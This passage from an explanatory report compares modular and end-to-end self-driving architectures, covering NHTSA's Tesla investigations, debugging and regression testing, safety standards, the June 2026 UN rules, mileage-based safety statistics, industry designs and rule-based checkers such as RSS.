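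The agency then requested a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks what FSD perceived at each signal and lane marking, whether this was accurate or conflicted with map data, and which manoeuvre the system planned. This is much the same information that a pipeline would log at its interfaces. Tesla asked for more time. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), the company still had to review 8,313 records by hand to find relevant incidents, and expected to process ten incidents a week after that. At that rate, 58 incidents would take about six weeks. Each answer also involves collecting videos, police reports and other documents, so this doesn't show how long Tesla's engineers need to debug a crash.

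Some causes of failure don't depend on the architecture. In a fatal Tesla crash in June 2026, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). An ordinary record of pedal positions was enough to suggest that the software wasn't at fault.

Sensors also complicate the comparison, because if glare hides a car from the camera, a readable interface can't recover it. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

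### How a repair can disturb other behaviour

Tesla's earlier trouble with "phantom braking", sudden slowing for no visible reason, shows why one behaviour is hard to repair in isolation. Complaints rose in late 2021, and some of Tesla's data matched the move to cameras alone. Tesla released two updates in early 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) recounts that reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and that the agency closed the case in June 2026. Tesla released those updates before it switched to a single network in version 12, so they are not evidence about repairing an end-to-end system.

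In both designs, such repairs can reduce needless braking but make the system miss more real obstacles. Suppose engineers test a system on 10,000 recorded scenes with strong glare, 100 of which contain a stopped car. The system brakes for 95 of the cars and brakes needlessly in 200 of the other scenes. After the engineers add many examples of harmless shadows and retrain it, the system brakes needlessly in only 50 scenes but brakes for only 90 of the cars. Total errors have fallen from 205 to 60, and drivers will complain less, but missed cars have doubled from 5 to 10. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the counts of correct and incorrect detections, and any trade-offs Tesla observed, for each update that reduced false braking in poor visibility.

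Retraining an end-to-end network can also break behaviours that worked before, because the network uses many of the same weights for different behaviours. An update that improves left turns might worsen how the car approaches a school bus. Software engineers call this kind of failure a *regression*. NHTSA noticed that Tesla often uses "regressions" as a metric in its internal documents and asked for a definition. This suggests that Tesla tracks regressions, but it doesn't show how common they are.

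Proving that an update caused no regressions takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour fails at most once in 10,000 encounters, engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. After a change to shared weights, they would in principle have to repeat this for every behaviour that matters. If they change only the planner in a strict pipeline, they know that detections on stored recordings will stay the same, but they still have to test what the new planner does with those detections, including in closed-loop driving.

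### Tools for debugging an end-to-end system

Engineers can add readable side outputs to an end-to-end system, such as bounding boxes or the state of a traffic light. Some drivers who complained to NHTSA said their Tesla's screen had displayed the wrong signal. That suggests a perception error only if the display and the driving decision use the same internal features. As UniAD's missed cars showed, the planner may use information that never appears in the readable output.

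Replay in simulation provides stronger evidence. Engineers rebuild the scene from recorded sensor data and change one thing at a time. If the car brakes once they remove the parked van, the van was probably hiding the pedestrian for too long. If it still doesn't brake, they can make the pedestrian larger, slower or brighter until the decision changes. This shows what the system responds to without anyone having to interpret its weights. The results depend on an accurate reconstruction, since a network may react to a flaw in the artificial images.

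To fix the fault, engineers typically search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, add them to the training data with the correct behaviour, and retrain. They then test the new version on scenes held back from training. They don't need to know which weights caused the failure, but the network may learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their main example, a network learns to drive by imitating a person, and its camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network can closely match the recorded braking by braking whenever the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so the network may never brake. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and drives better.

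To fix this, they trained a policy that could work with many different subsets of the inputs, then tested which subset gave good behaviour by letting the system act or by asking an expert. Recordings alone often can't show which subset is right, because the light and the pedestrian predict braking equally well in the data. The small network that scored well on nuScenes without any view of the road used a similar shortcut.

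A modular system with a learned planner can also suffer from causal confusion, for example by relying on the car's recent speed. But the cause is easier to investigate, because engineers can list the planner's inputs and remove them one by one. When the input is camera images, the misleading cue could be anything in view.

### Do a driving model's stated reasons match its actions?

Some newer systems write a short rationale before they plan, such as "a pedestrian is stepping out, so brake". For debugging, it matters whether the rationale agrees with the action and whether it influences the action.

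*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a driving model of this kind, measured how well the model's planned paths agreed with its text. The team translated each path into simple manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning left, and compared these with the behaviour the text described. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a match improved consistency by 37%. This makes the text a better guide to what the car will do, but it doesn't show that the text determines the path. A model could choose a path from its camera features and generate a matching explanation.

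*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested influence more directly. The researchers trained vision-language models on driving scenes with written reasoning that matched the correct plan. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing the car's motion data and navigation instructions lowered them a lot. The models seem to have learned to plan mostly from those shortcuts, with the reasoning as a by-product. Other models may rely on their reasoning more, so each one needs its own test. The most direct test is to replace "a pedestrian is stepping out" with "the road is clear" in the reasoning and see whether the car still brakes.

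*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* found that a model can recognise a hazard and still not act on it. Even when the model describes the hazard accurately, an engineer who took that rationale at face value would look for the fault in the wrong place.

### How much of the modular advantage is measured?

The best measured evidence is about finding the causes of failures. Look used UniAD's readable outputs to trace 31 of its crashes to its planner, though the causes of many more remained ambiguous. The Uber and Cruise investigations are also consistent with readable outputs making causes easier to find, but neither included an end-to-end system for comparison.

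Little evidence supports the usual claim that modular systems are easier to repair. Waymo took 44 and 66 days to begin its software fixes, but there are no equivalent dates for Tesla's visibility update. Even if there were, a difference in repair times could easily arise because Waymo owns and monitors all the affected cars, while Tesla's customers own theirs and are responsible for supervising them.

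None of the four modular failures was clearly the fault of a single part. This sample probably exaggerates how often interactions cause failures, because engineers tend to catch simple faults before anyone gets hurt. But it suggests that readable interfaces help least with the failures that survive ordinary testing. A system with 20 parts or features has 190 pairs that could interact badly, and each part's log may look reasonable even when a pair does.

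A fair experiment would compare a modular and an end-to-end system that drive equally well and use the same sensors. Researchers would plant the same kinds of faults in both, such as poor detection of cyclists in the rain, and give separate teams of engineers a fixed amount of time to find and fix them. They would then count the faults each team found and fixed, and test both systems on new scenes to see what else the repairs had changed.

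## How do regulators approve a driving system that has learned its behaviour?

In much of the world, an outside authority has to accept that a car is safe enough before it goes on sale, and that is harder when nobody wrote the rules the car drives by. The industry's older safety standard suits modular pipelines much better than end-to-end systems. Newer standards, and the rules for driverless cars that a UN forum adopted in June 2026, rely more on evidence of safe behaviour and seem to leave the choice of architecture to the manufacturer.

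### Why the older standard favours modules

ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, is the car industry's main standard for *functional safety*, the prevention of harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers start with a hazard, such as the car failing to brake for a pedestrian. They rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could still avoid the harm. These ratings place serious hazards on a scale from A to D, with D the most demanding. They then divide the goal of avoiding the hazard into requirements for individual components, and link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

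Engineers can easily divide a safety goal among the components of a modular pipeline. They might require the detector to report any pedestrian within 40 metres in a fifth of a second, and the planner to stop the car before it reaches any pedestrian the detector reports. A single network like PilotNet has no component responsible for detecting pedestrians, so engineers can only assign the entire goal to the network.

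The standard also lets engineers split a demanding requirement between redundant components. If a camera detector and a radar detector can each trigger the brakes, building both to level B may satisfy a level D requirement, which can be much cheaper than building one detector to level D. The split is valid only if the detectors are independent enough that no shared cause disables both. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument for modular systems needs a similar assumption, and heavy rain can make both assumptions false. Developers of end-to-end systems can use the same provision by adding an independent checker.

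Much of this stops working when a system learns its behaviour from training data. Nobody can completely define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so developers specify it with examples, and no identifiable group of weights implements the requirement. Ordinary code checks also become almost useless. ISO 26262 recommends measuring how much of a program the tests execute, but a simple image network runs the same lines of code for every picture, so one photograph of an empty road could execute all of them.

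A learned detector inside a pipeline has the same problem, but the pipeline confines it to the detector. An assessor can't trace a missed pedestrian to a line of code, but can still check the detector's output and what the planner does with it.

Even the list of things a car must respond to is hard to write down. In May 2026, experts finalising the UN rules considered whether the definition of "other road user" should include animals, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The minutes are in *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

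### What three newer standards add

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm from systems that work as designed. Engineers search for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or a person crossing away from a crosswalk, that expose a weakness in the design. They test the known ones and keep looking for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard covers crashes like Uber's in Tempe, where the software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg although no part had broken down.

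ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this kind of work to the training data. A developer sets safety requirements for a dataset just as for a component. For example, the dataset might need enough accurately labelled examples of pedestrians partly hidden by parked vans, at night and in rain. If the finished network misses such pedestrians, engineers can check whether the dataset met its requirements. This restores some traceability, since engineers can trace a failure back to the data, though not to the network's weights.

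The UL 4600 standard, first published in 2020, covers the *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer has to address each relevant item or justify leaving it out. For example, a developer who uses simulations and road data to support a claim that the car yields to pedestrians might have to explain how the simulations represent people on crutches. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a design, so a developer can write a safety case for an end-to-end system. But because such a system has no readable parts, more of the evidence has to come from testing the whole car.

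### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely matched sets of rules for cars that perform the whole driving task. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the US and China, and each member decides how to bring it into national law. Twelve members, including the US, China, the EU and Japan, voted for the global regulation, and three abstained.

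Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a much shorter wait, of about a month, for the rules to take effect.

The rules rely more on management, argument and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark, as Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained in minutes on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes the main elements of the draft global regulation. The right-hand column below lists what a readable interface might contribute to each.

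| Element | What the manufacturer has to do | How a readable interface might help |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited safety processes from development through to use on the road | Very little, because auditors examine the organisation |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk in its stated operating conditions | Engineers can make separate arguments about perception and planning |
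| Credible testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show how far to trust the simulator | Engineers can test the planner without simulating camera images |
| In-service monitoring | Investigate and report safety-relevant events, and learn from them | Logs may show which part went wrong |
| Data recording | Store safety-related data in a standard format and explain how to interpret it | Lists of objects take up far less space than video |

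The performance requirements are broad. According to Sidley, one requirement for an automated driving system (ADS) is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but the draft has no numerical limits. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A July 2026 guidance proposal on GlobalAutoRegs describes this benchmark as technology-neutral. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply it, for instance with a model of a reference driver, and no approach counts as better than the others.

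### Does the UN text favour an architecture?

The available evidence suggests that the UN rules don't require a particular technology. Sidley found no such requirement in the draft, and *Shaping the standard* (2026), from the European association of car-parts suppliers, CLEPA, calls the framework "strictly technology-neutral". CLEPA's experts helped write the framework, so this isn't an independent judgement. But in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed that the UN group identify the issues that end-to-end systems raise and discuss whether such systems need requirements of their own. This suggests that the rules didn't already contain such requirements.

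The rules also don't seem to require manufacturers to show how a network's internal features led to its decision. Manufacturers must, however, investigate events and help authorities interpret the recorded data, which requires some explanation of what happened.

Japan's proposal lists three difficulties with end-to-end systems: limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and trouble finding the root cause of an accident. Poor reproducibility is probably the easiest to fix. A network with fixed weights can give the same output again if the company stores the input and controls sources of randomness in the computer.

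Storage costs more without a readable interface. Suppose a planner receives data on 50 objects ten times a second, with ten four-byte numbers for each object. Logging this data takes 20 kilobytes per second. Compressed video from eight cameras, at 5 megabits per second each, takes 5 megabytes per second, or 250 times as much. Compression may also alter details that affected the network. CLEPA warns that excessive data requirements would raise storage costs. A modular system needs the video too if the fault lies in perception, so its advantage applies only to investigating the planner.

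A new UN group will hold its first official meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. Its mandate requires technology-neutral proposals, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule aimed only at end-to-end systems. But the group could propose a general rule that costs developers of end-to-end systems more to satisfy, such as a duty to reproduce any decision that led to a crash.

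### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of *p* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

To show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *p* per mile, a failure-free drive has to be long enough that a system with rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. This requires *n* ≥ ln(20)/*p* miles, or about 3/*p*. For a US-like rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, treating each death as a separate event, the distance is about 275 million miles. If one death occurs along the way, it rises to about 435 million.

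Waymo's total of 271 million driverless miles by September 2026 is almost the same as the zero-death figure. But successive versions of its software drove those miles, so they don't establish the safety of the current version. Between March and September, Waymo's cars drove roughly 8.4 million miles a month. If a company with a fleet that size released a retrained model every month, each version would drive far too few miles to establish its safety before the next one replaced it. Even if a version caused no deaths in its month, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would be about 36 per 100 million miles, 33 times the US-like rate.

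Comparing rates of more frequent events gives a result much sooner. If the same version had three crashes with an airbag deployment in its 8.4 million miles, the upper limit on its rate of such crashes would be 0.92 per million miles, well below Waymo's human benchmark of 1.68. A fleet that drives only a million miles a month, about what Tesla's driverless cars managed in September, couldn't show that its rate was below the benchmark after one month, even with no such crashes, because its upper limit would be 3.0.

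Near misses are more common still. In an October 2026 presentation on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission reported testing warning measures on driving records that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A ranking based on the distance to the vehicle ahead would rate a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Such measures may not predict an automated car's crashes as well, because a network could keep a safe distance from the car ahead and still fail to recognise a pedestrian.

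### What happens when the model changes?

In regulated safety systems, the car doesn't keep learning on the road. According to a paper summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, retraining produces a new version that the manufacturer must validate and assess again before releasing it in a controlled update. Developers can't drive 275 million miles for every update, so they have to reuse evidence from older versions.

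One way is to replay the old version's recorded drives in simulation with the new model. Suppose the old version drove 275 million miles without a death, and the new one decides the same way except in scenes that make up 2% of the distance. Simulating about 5.5 million miles of those scenes without a death would show that those scenes add less than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles overall. Adding this to the limit for the unchanged scenes gives a combined limit about twice as high as the original one. This result is much weaker than 275 million new miles would give, but it takes a fiftieth of the distance.

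The calculation depends on the simulator and on what counts as the same decision. Shladover (2022) notes in *Evaluating Safety of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* that the most safety-critical events are rare, hard to test for technical and ethical reasons, and very hard to simulate. A retrained end-to-end network might steer slightly differently in every scene, so engineers would need to justify a threshold below which a difference doesn't matter. If they change only the planner of a strict pipeline, they can at least reuse the detector's test results.

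Component tests can also reduce the amount of testing needed, because engineers can multiply the miss rates of redundant detectors instead of waiting for both to fail together. As in the earlier camera and radar example, most of this reduction disappears if the same vehicles are hard for both to detect. Engineers need road data to check whether the failures overlap, and overlapping failures may be too rare to observe.

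The Netherlands has proposed that regulators focus more on assessing the company and less on assessing individual models. In an October 2026 presentation, it described an AI management system that would cover how a manufacturer collects data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors cars in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, one benefit is that manufacturers would not need re-approval for every model update. This would suit developers who retrain often, whatever their architecture. But it would also rely heavily on audits, and a company can follow a sound process and still release a worse model.

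### Supervised systems in Europe

The June rules don't cover driver assistance (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Systems such as Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving face an easier test, because the driver remains responsible.

UN Regulation No. 171 sets the requirements for driver assistance systems. It states that a system may not be able to follow every traffic rule in every country, and treats the driver's continued involvement as compensation for this. A driverless car has no driver to compensate, so its safety case would have to address the problem with evidence. The regulation also warns that drivers may rely on the system too much.

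A manufacturer whose technology doesn't fit the existing requirements can apply for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. According to the European Commission, the manufacturer first applies to the approval authority of one member state, such as the Dutch RDW. It has to show that its technology is at least as safe as technology that meets the existing requirements. The authority can then grant a provisional approval that is valid in its own territory and that other member states may accept, while the Commission decides on approval for the whole EU.

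Neither route requires the manufacturer to make the network's internal features readable. An RDW approval of Tesla's supervised system would therefore be good evidence that European rules allow end-to-end networks in driver assistance. It would be weak evidence that the same software could pass as a driverless system, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate approval rules for those systems.

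### The United States and China

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without prior approval from an authority. Those standards must be specific and objective, which makes a flexible safety case a poor fit. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the draft, including its possible effects on innovation.

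NHTSA's plans for driverless cars are so far largely voluntary. From July 2026 to July 2027, it is collecting comments on new guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases. A separate proposal, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, would create a voluntary national programme of evaluation and oversight. For now, federal regulators act against unsafe designs mostly after deployment, through investigations and recalls like those of Tesla and Waymo.

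China has chosen a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, which was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers self-driving cars that may ask a person to take over and those that need no such person within their operating conditions. China's UN representative said the national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions. For example, a car that has to end its trip because of a problem must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside, or in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Requirements like this concern what the car does, so either architecture could meet them.

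### Does certification protect modular designs?

Supporters of readable systems can reasonably argue that certification favours them. A developer whose system has separate parts can split requirements, reuse test results and show an assessor where a failure began. The UN rules also give assessors considerable discretion. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions. An assessor who distrusts opaque networks could ask for more evidence, even though the text is neutral. Some governments share that distrust. In 2022, a French expert told the UN group that transparency was the basis for trust in AI (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

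The opposing view is that regulators should judge how a car drives and leave its design to engineers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Russia's expert argued in an earlier debate that AI is software, and therefore a design feature for which the UN shouldn't develop requirements. The expert also said that the performance of AI systems was impossible to verify, and suggested using audits to handle the risk. The June rules largely follow this approach. A UK proposal would go further by letting suppliers get approval for a complete driving system as a separate unit, which carmakers could then install in different models. This would require a clear boundary between the driving system and the vehicle, but not between perception and planning within the system.

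Readable designs seem somewhat cheaper to certify, but certification doesn't seem to keep end-to-end systems off the road. There don't appear to be public figures for the saving, but it should matter less as fleets grow, because much of the cost of a safety case doesn't depend on the number of cars. Suppose a readable interface saves a company $50 million in testing and documentation. Over 1,000 robotaxis, that is $50,000 per car, enough to influence the choice of design. For a carmaker that sells a million cars with the same software, it is $50 per car, and a small difference in how well the system drives would probably matter more.

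## What have driving companies chosen to build?

Approval rules largely let manufacturers choose the architecture, so their choices show which designs they expect to work and sell. Most large developers have moved away from pipelines of many small modules, but few have replaced them with a single opaque network. They usually train a few large models together. These models pass information mostly as learned features but still produce some readable outputs. Several developers also check the planned path against explicit rules before the car follows it.

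The industry sorts driving systems by level of automation. At Level 2, the driver must supervise the car at all times. "Level 2++" is an informal name for Level 2 systems that can handle most of a trip, including city streets. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within its stated operating conditions.

### Readable outputs beside learned features

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model with several parts. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data quickly enough for the car to react immediately. A slower part, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane is physically clear, it can prompt the car to turn around. A decoder then uses the output of both parts to forecast what other road users will do, draw a map and propose paths.

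The parts of Waymo's driving model pass learned features to each other, and Waymo trains them together. But the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in readable form. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it. A separate layer checks the smaller model's proposed paths against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer "non-negotiable" for expanding safely at Level 4. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, however, so engineers may not be able to read every reason for its decisions.

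General Motors has a similar design, which *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) presents as a middle way between modular and end-to-end systems. GM's planner receives learned features along with readable tracks and a map. Guardrails then check that its path is physically feasible, stays within drivable space and keeps safety margins. GM wants to base its whole range on this system, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars.

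Neither design is a strict pipeline. As in UniAD, learned features can influence the plan without appearing in any readable output.

### Explicit rules and second planners

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, relies more on written rules. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, was lead author on the 2008 paper about Boss, the modular car that won DARPA's city race. In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Urmson (2024) argues that nobody can write down when to move into a small gap on a freeway, so a truck should learn this from expert drivers. But some rules, such as stopping at red lights, are clear enough to write down, and Aurora calls these *invariants*.

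Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains how Aurora's software combines invariants with learning from expert driving. The software proposes many manoeuvres that the truck can physically perform, ranks them using the invariants and a score learned mainly from expert driving, and starts on the best one. It repeats this many times a second. Bagnell points out that engineers can write the rule "don't depart the roadway" only if the system has a meaningful representation of a roadway. Aurora also uses readable internal predictions for debugging, for instance to check whether a truck missed a traffic light or misread its colour.

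Torc, another truck developer, adds hand-written rules and arbitration around its learned modules, although it describes writing such rules as slow manual work. Mobileye bases its driving policy on *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of five rules it published in 2017 to turn unwritten conventions, such as keeping a safe distance, into mathematics that a car can apply.

NVIDIA runs a classical planning stack and a "reasoning" stack side by side. Each generates a path, and an arbitration layer picks one in real time. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, 2026), a sponsored report, covers NVIDIA's presentation of this design at a Japanese industry summit in September 2026. The reasoning stack comes from the Alpamayo family of models. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and can give reasons for its decisions in words, though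 these don't necessarily determine the path. NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion parameters for use in a car.

Arbitration is harder than checking in one respect, because an arbiter may have to choose between two acceptable paths, while a checker only has to decide whether one path is acceptable. Suppose one stack plans to pass a parked van and the other plans to wait behind it. Either plan may be safe, but switching between them every half second would be unsafe.

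### Single networks

Tesla has gone furthest towards a single network. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that versions 13 and 14 of its Full Self-Driving software added audio input and several seconds of memory to the design introduced in version 12, and that the latest version may combine several models. It is unclear whether a separate component checks the network's decisions. Tesla also uses cheaper sensors, and Nebot and Berrio Perez put Waymo's hardware cost per vehicle at roughly ten times that of a comparably capable Tesla.

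Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, licenses a driving system to carmakers. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive Alex Kendall agreed with a description of the system as sensor inputs, motion output and a "gigantic neural net in the middle". But he said Wayve can't just add data and hope the errors disappear, so the architecture also has to be functionally safe and support a safety case. According to the Reuters article *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (Claims Journal, 2026), the system produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. The map isn't an independent check on the planned path if the same network produces both.

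The Chinese developer Momenta is building a *world model* called R7, which learns physical regularities from large amounts of recorded driving. Momenta plans to use the same line of technology in mass-market cars and driverless vehicles. Horizon Robotics, another Chinese company, provides end-to-end driving technology through a joint venture with the car-parts supplier Aumovio, according to the same summit report.

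| Company | What is learned | What stays readable | Independent checker | Level | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Perception, forecasts and planning | Objects, road layout, maps | Yes, AI-based | 4 | About 3,000 robotaxis in June 2026 |
| Tesla | Everything from camera images to controls | Objects on the driver's screen | Unclear | 2, with some driverless robotaxis | Customers' cars, plus nearly 2 million driverless miles |
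| Wayve | Everything from sensor data to motion | A safety map | Unclear | 2, with driverless cars planned | Supervised UK rides, consumer cars planned from 2027 |
| Mobileye | Perception | RSS rules and the distances they use | Rules form the basis of the planner | 2 and above | Driver assistance on sale |
| NVIDIA | The reasoning stack and parts of the classical one | Classical stack's outputs, stated reasons | Arbitration between two stacks | 2, with Level 4 planned | Mercedes-Benz cars |
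| GM | Shared features and path generation | Tracks and maps | Guardrails on the path | 2 to 4 intended | Planned for the whole product range |
| Aurora | Perception and most of the ranking | Roadway, traffic lights, forecasts | Rules inside the planner | 4 | 200 driverless trucks planned by the end of 2026 |
| Momenta | World model trained on fleet data | Unclear | Unclear | 2, with driverless cars planned | 26 carmaker partners |

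### How an independent checker works

Designs vary, but a typical checker goes through these steps several times a second:

1. The planner sends a proposed path, which lists the car's positions and speeds over the next few seconds.
2. The checker tests whether the car can physically follow it. A turn with a 20-metre radius at 15 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of 15² / 20 ≈ 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually provide.
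3. It compares the path with the road layout and traffic rules. A path that runs a red light or leaves the road fails.
4. It works out where other road users could be and whether the path leaves them enough room.
5. If the path passes, the car follows it. Otherwise, the checker substitutes a path from a backup planner or brings the car to a controlled stop.

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker of this kind for an end-to-end network, TransFuser++. The checker scores the network's path on a map of risks around the car and switches to a conventional planner if the risk is too high. The rules behind the map are readable and ranked by priority. For example, the car has right of way at an intersection by default. A higher-priority rule removes it if an emergency vehicle is within 20 metres of the intersection or about to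 enter it. The highest-priority rule restores it if the car is already in the intersection, presumably because stopping there would block the way.

In simulated scenes where another vehicle ran a red light, the checker and backup planner together reduced collisions by 89% compared with the network alone. But they received perfect information about other vehicles' speeds and lanes, and about which ones were emergency vehicles. The result shows that readable rules can correct a learned planner's mistakes when perception is nearly perfect. A real car, with less accurate perception, would probably benefit less.

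### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in numbers

The best-known RSS rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes fairly gently. The minimum distance is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*𝒻² / (2*b*𝒻)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. *b*ᵣ is the minimum braking the rear car will apply, and *b*𝒻 is the maximum braking assumed for the front car. If *d* is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

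Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. It commits to braking at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car might brake at 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21² / 8 ≈ 55.1 metres to stop.
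- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres. If a learned planner copied human drivers and proposed following at 30 metres, a checker using this rule would reject the path and make the car drop back.

The minimum distance depends on the assumptions. It would fall to about 32 metres if engineers expected the front car to brake at no more than 6 m/s². A larger distance is safer in an emergency but makes other drivers more likely to cut in, which forces the car to drop back again. RSS leaves this trade-off to engineers and regulators, but expresses it in a few numbers they can debate.

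Publishing the rule also let outsiders correct it. In *Minimum safe distance*, Braun (2018) derived the formula independently and found that the original made the distance too long by ½*a*ρ², an error a LinkedIn user had also spotted. In this example the error is only 25 centimetres. Finding a comparable error in a learned planner's following distance would require tests at many speeds, because the rule isn't written out anywhere in the network.

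### What a checker can't catch

A checker that relies on the main system's perception is affected by the same mistakes. In the RSS example, suppose the front car is travelling at 15 metres per second, but perception reports 20. The car behind needs a gap of 51 metres, yet the checker would accept 45. If perception misses the front car entirely, the checker cannot check the gap at all. Another RSS rule calls for caution where visibility is limited, such as near a parked van that may hide a pedestrian, but the car can apply it only if it recognises that the van is blocking its view.

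These shared mistakes can remove most of a checker's benefit. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 kilometres, and the checker stops 99% of them. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once every million kilometres, which makes the car 100 times safer. But if perception errors cause a fifth of the dangerous paths, and the checker catches none of those and 99% of the rest, then 20.8% get through. That is one every 48,000 kilometres, which makes the car only about 5 times safer.

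Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but its 2025 description suggests that the readable objects used for validation come from the same sensor-processing component that supplies the planner. If so, the layer is better at catching planning errors than perception errors. Engineers could reduce the overlap by giving the layer its own sensor data, such as lidar readings that show something solid ahead even when the detector can't identify it. A camera-only car has fewer ways to do this.

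A checker can also have the wrong rules or misapply the right ones. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in late 2025, around the time the company described its validation layer. If the layer was already running, it either didn't cover stopped school buses properly or received the wrong information about them.

Even rejecting an unsafe plan helps only if the alternative is safer. Cruise's car should have stopped in place instead of pulling over. False alarms can also be dangerous, because unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, but Uber's attempt to avoid them delayed braking in Tempe.

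### Why companies left many-module designs

Waymo emphasises maintenance. It says that early systems' separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights became "modular spaghetti" that was unmaintainable at scale. The complaint is credible because Waymo's project began in 2009, when separate modules were standard.

Companies also expect larger models to make better use of data. Waymo argues that larger models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models and learn from the data what is relevant. Agarwal makes a similar case for GM, arguing that modular systems need less data but don't extend as well to new places and rare situations. Neither company published a comparison with its old design at equal cost, so the controlled tests are better evidence of how much a readable interface reduces performance.

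The third reason is that hand-written rules can't cover every situation. Wayve's vice-president of AI told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted. Bagnell, by contrast, thinks written rules are especially useful in very rare situations, because there are few examples to learn from and even expert drivers may make mistakes.

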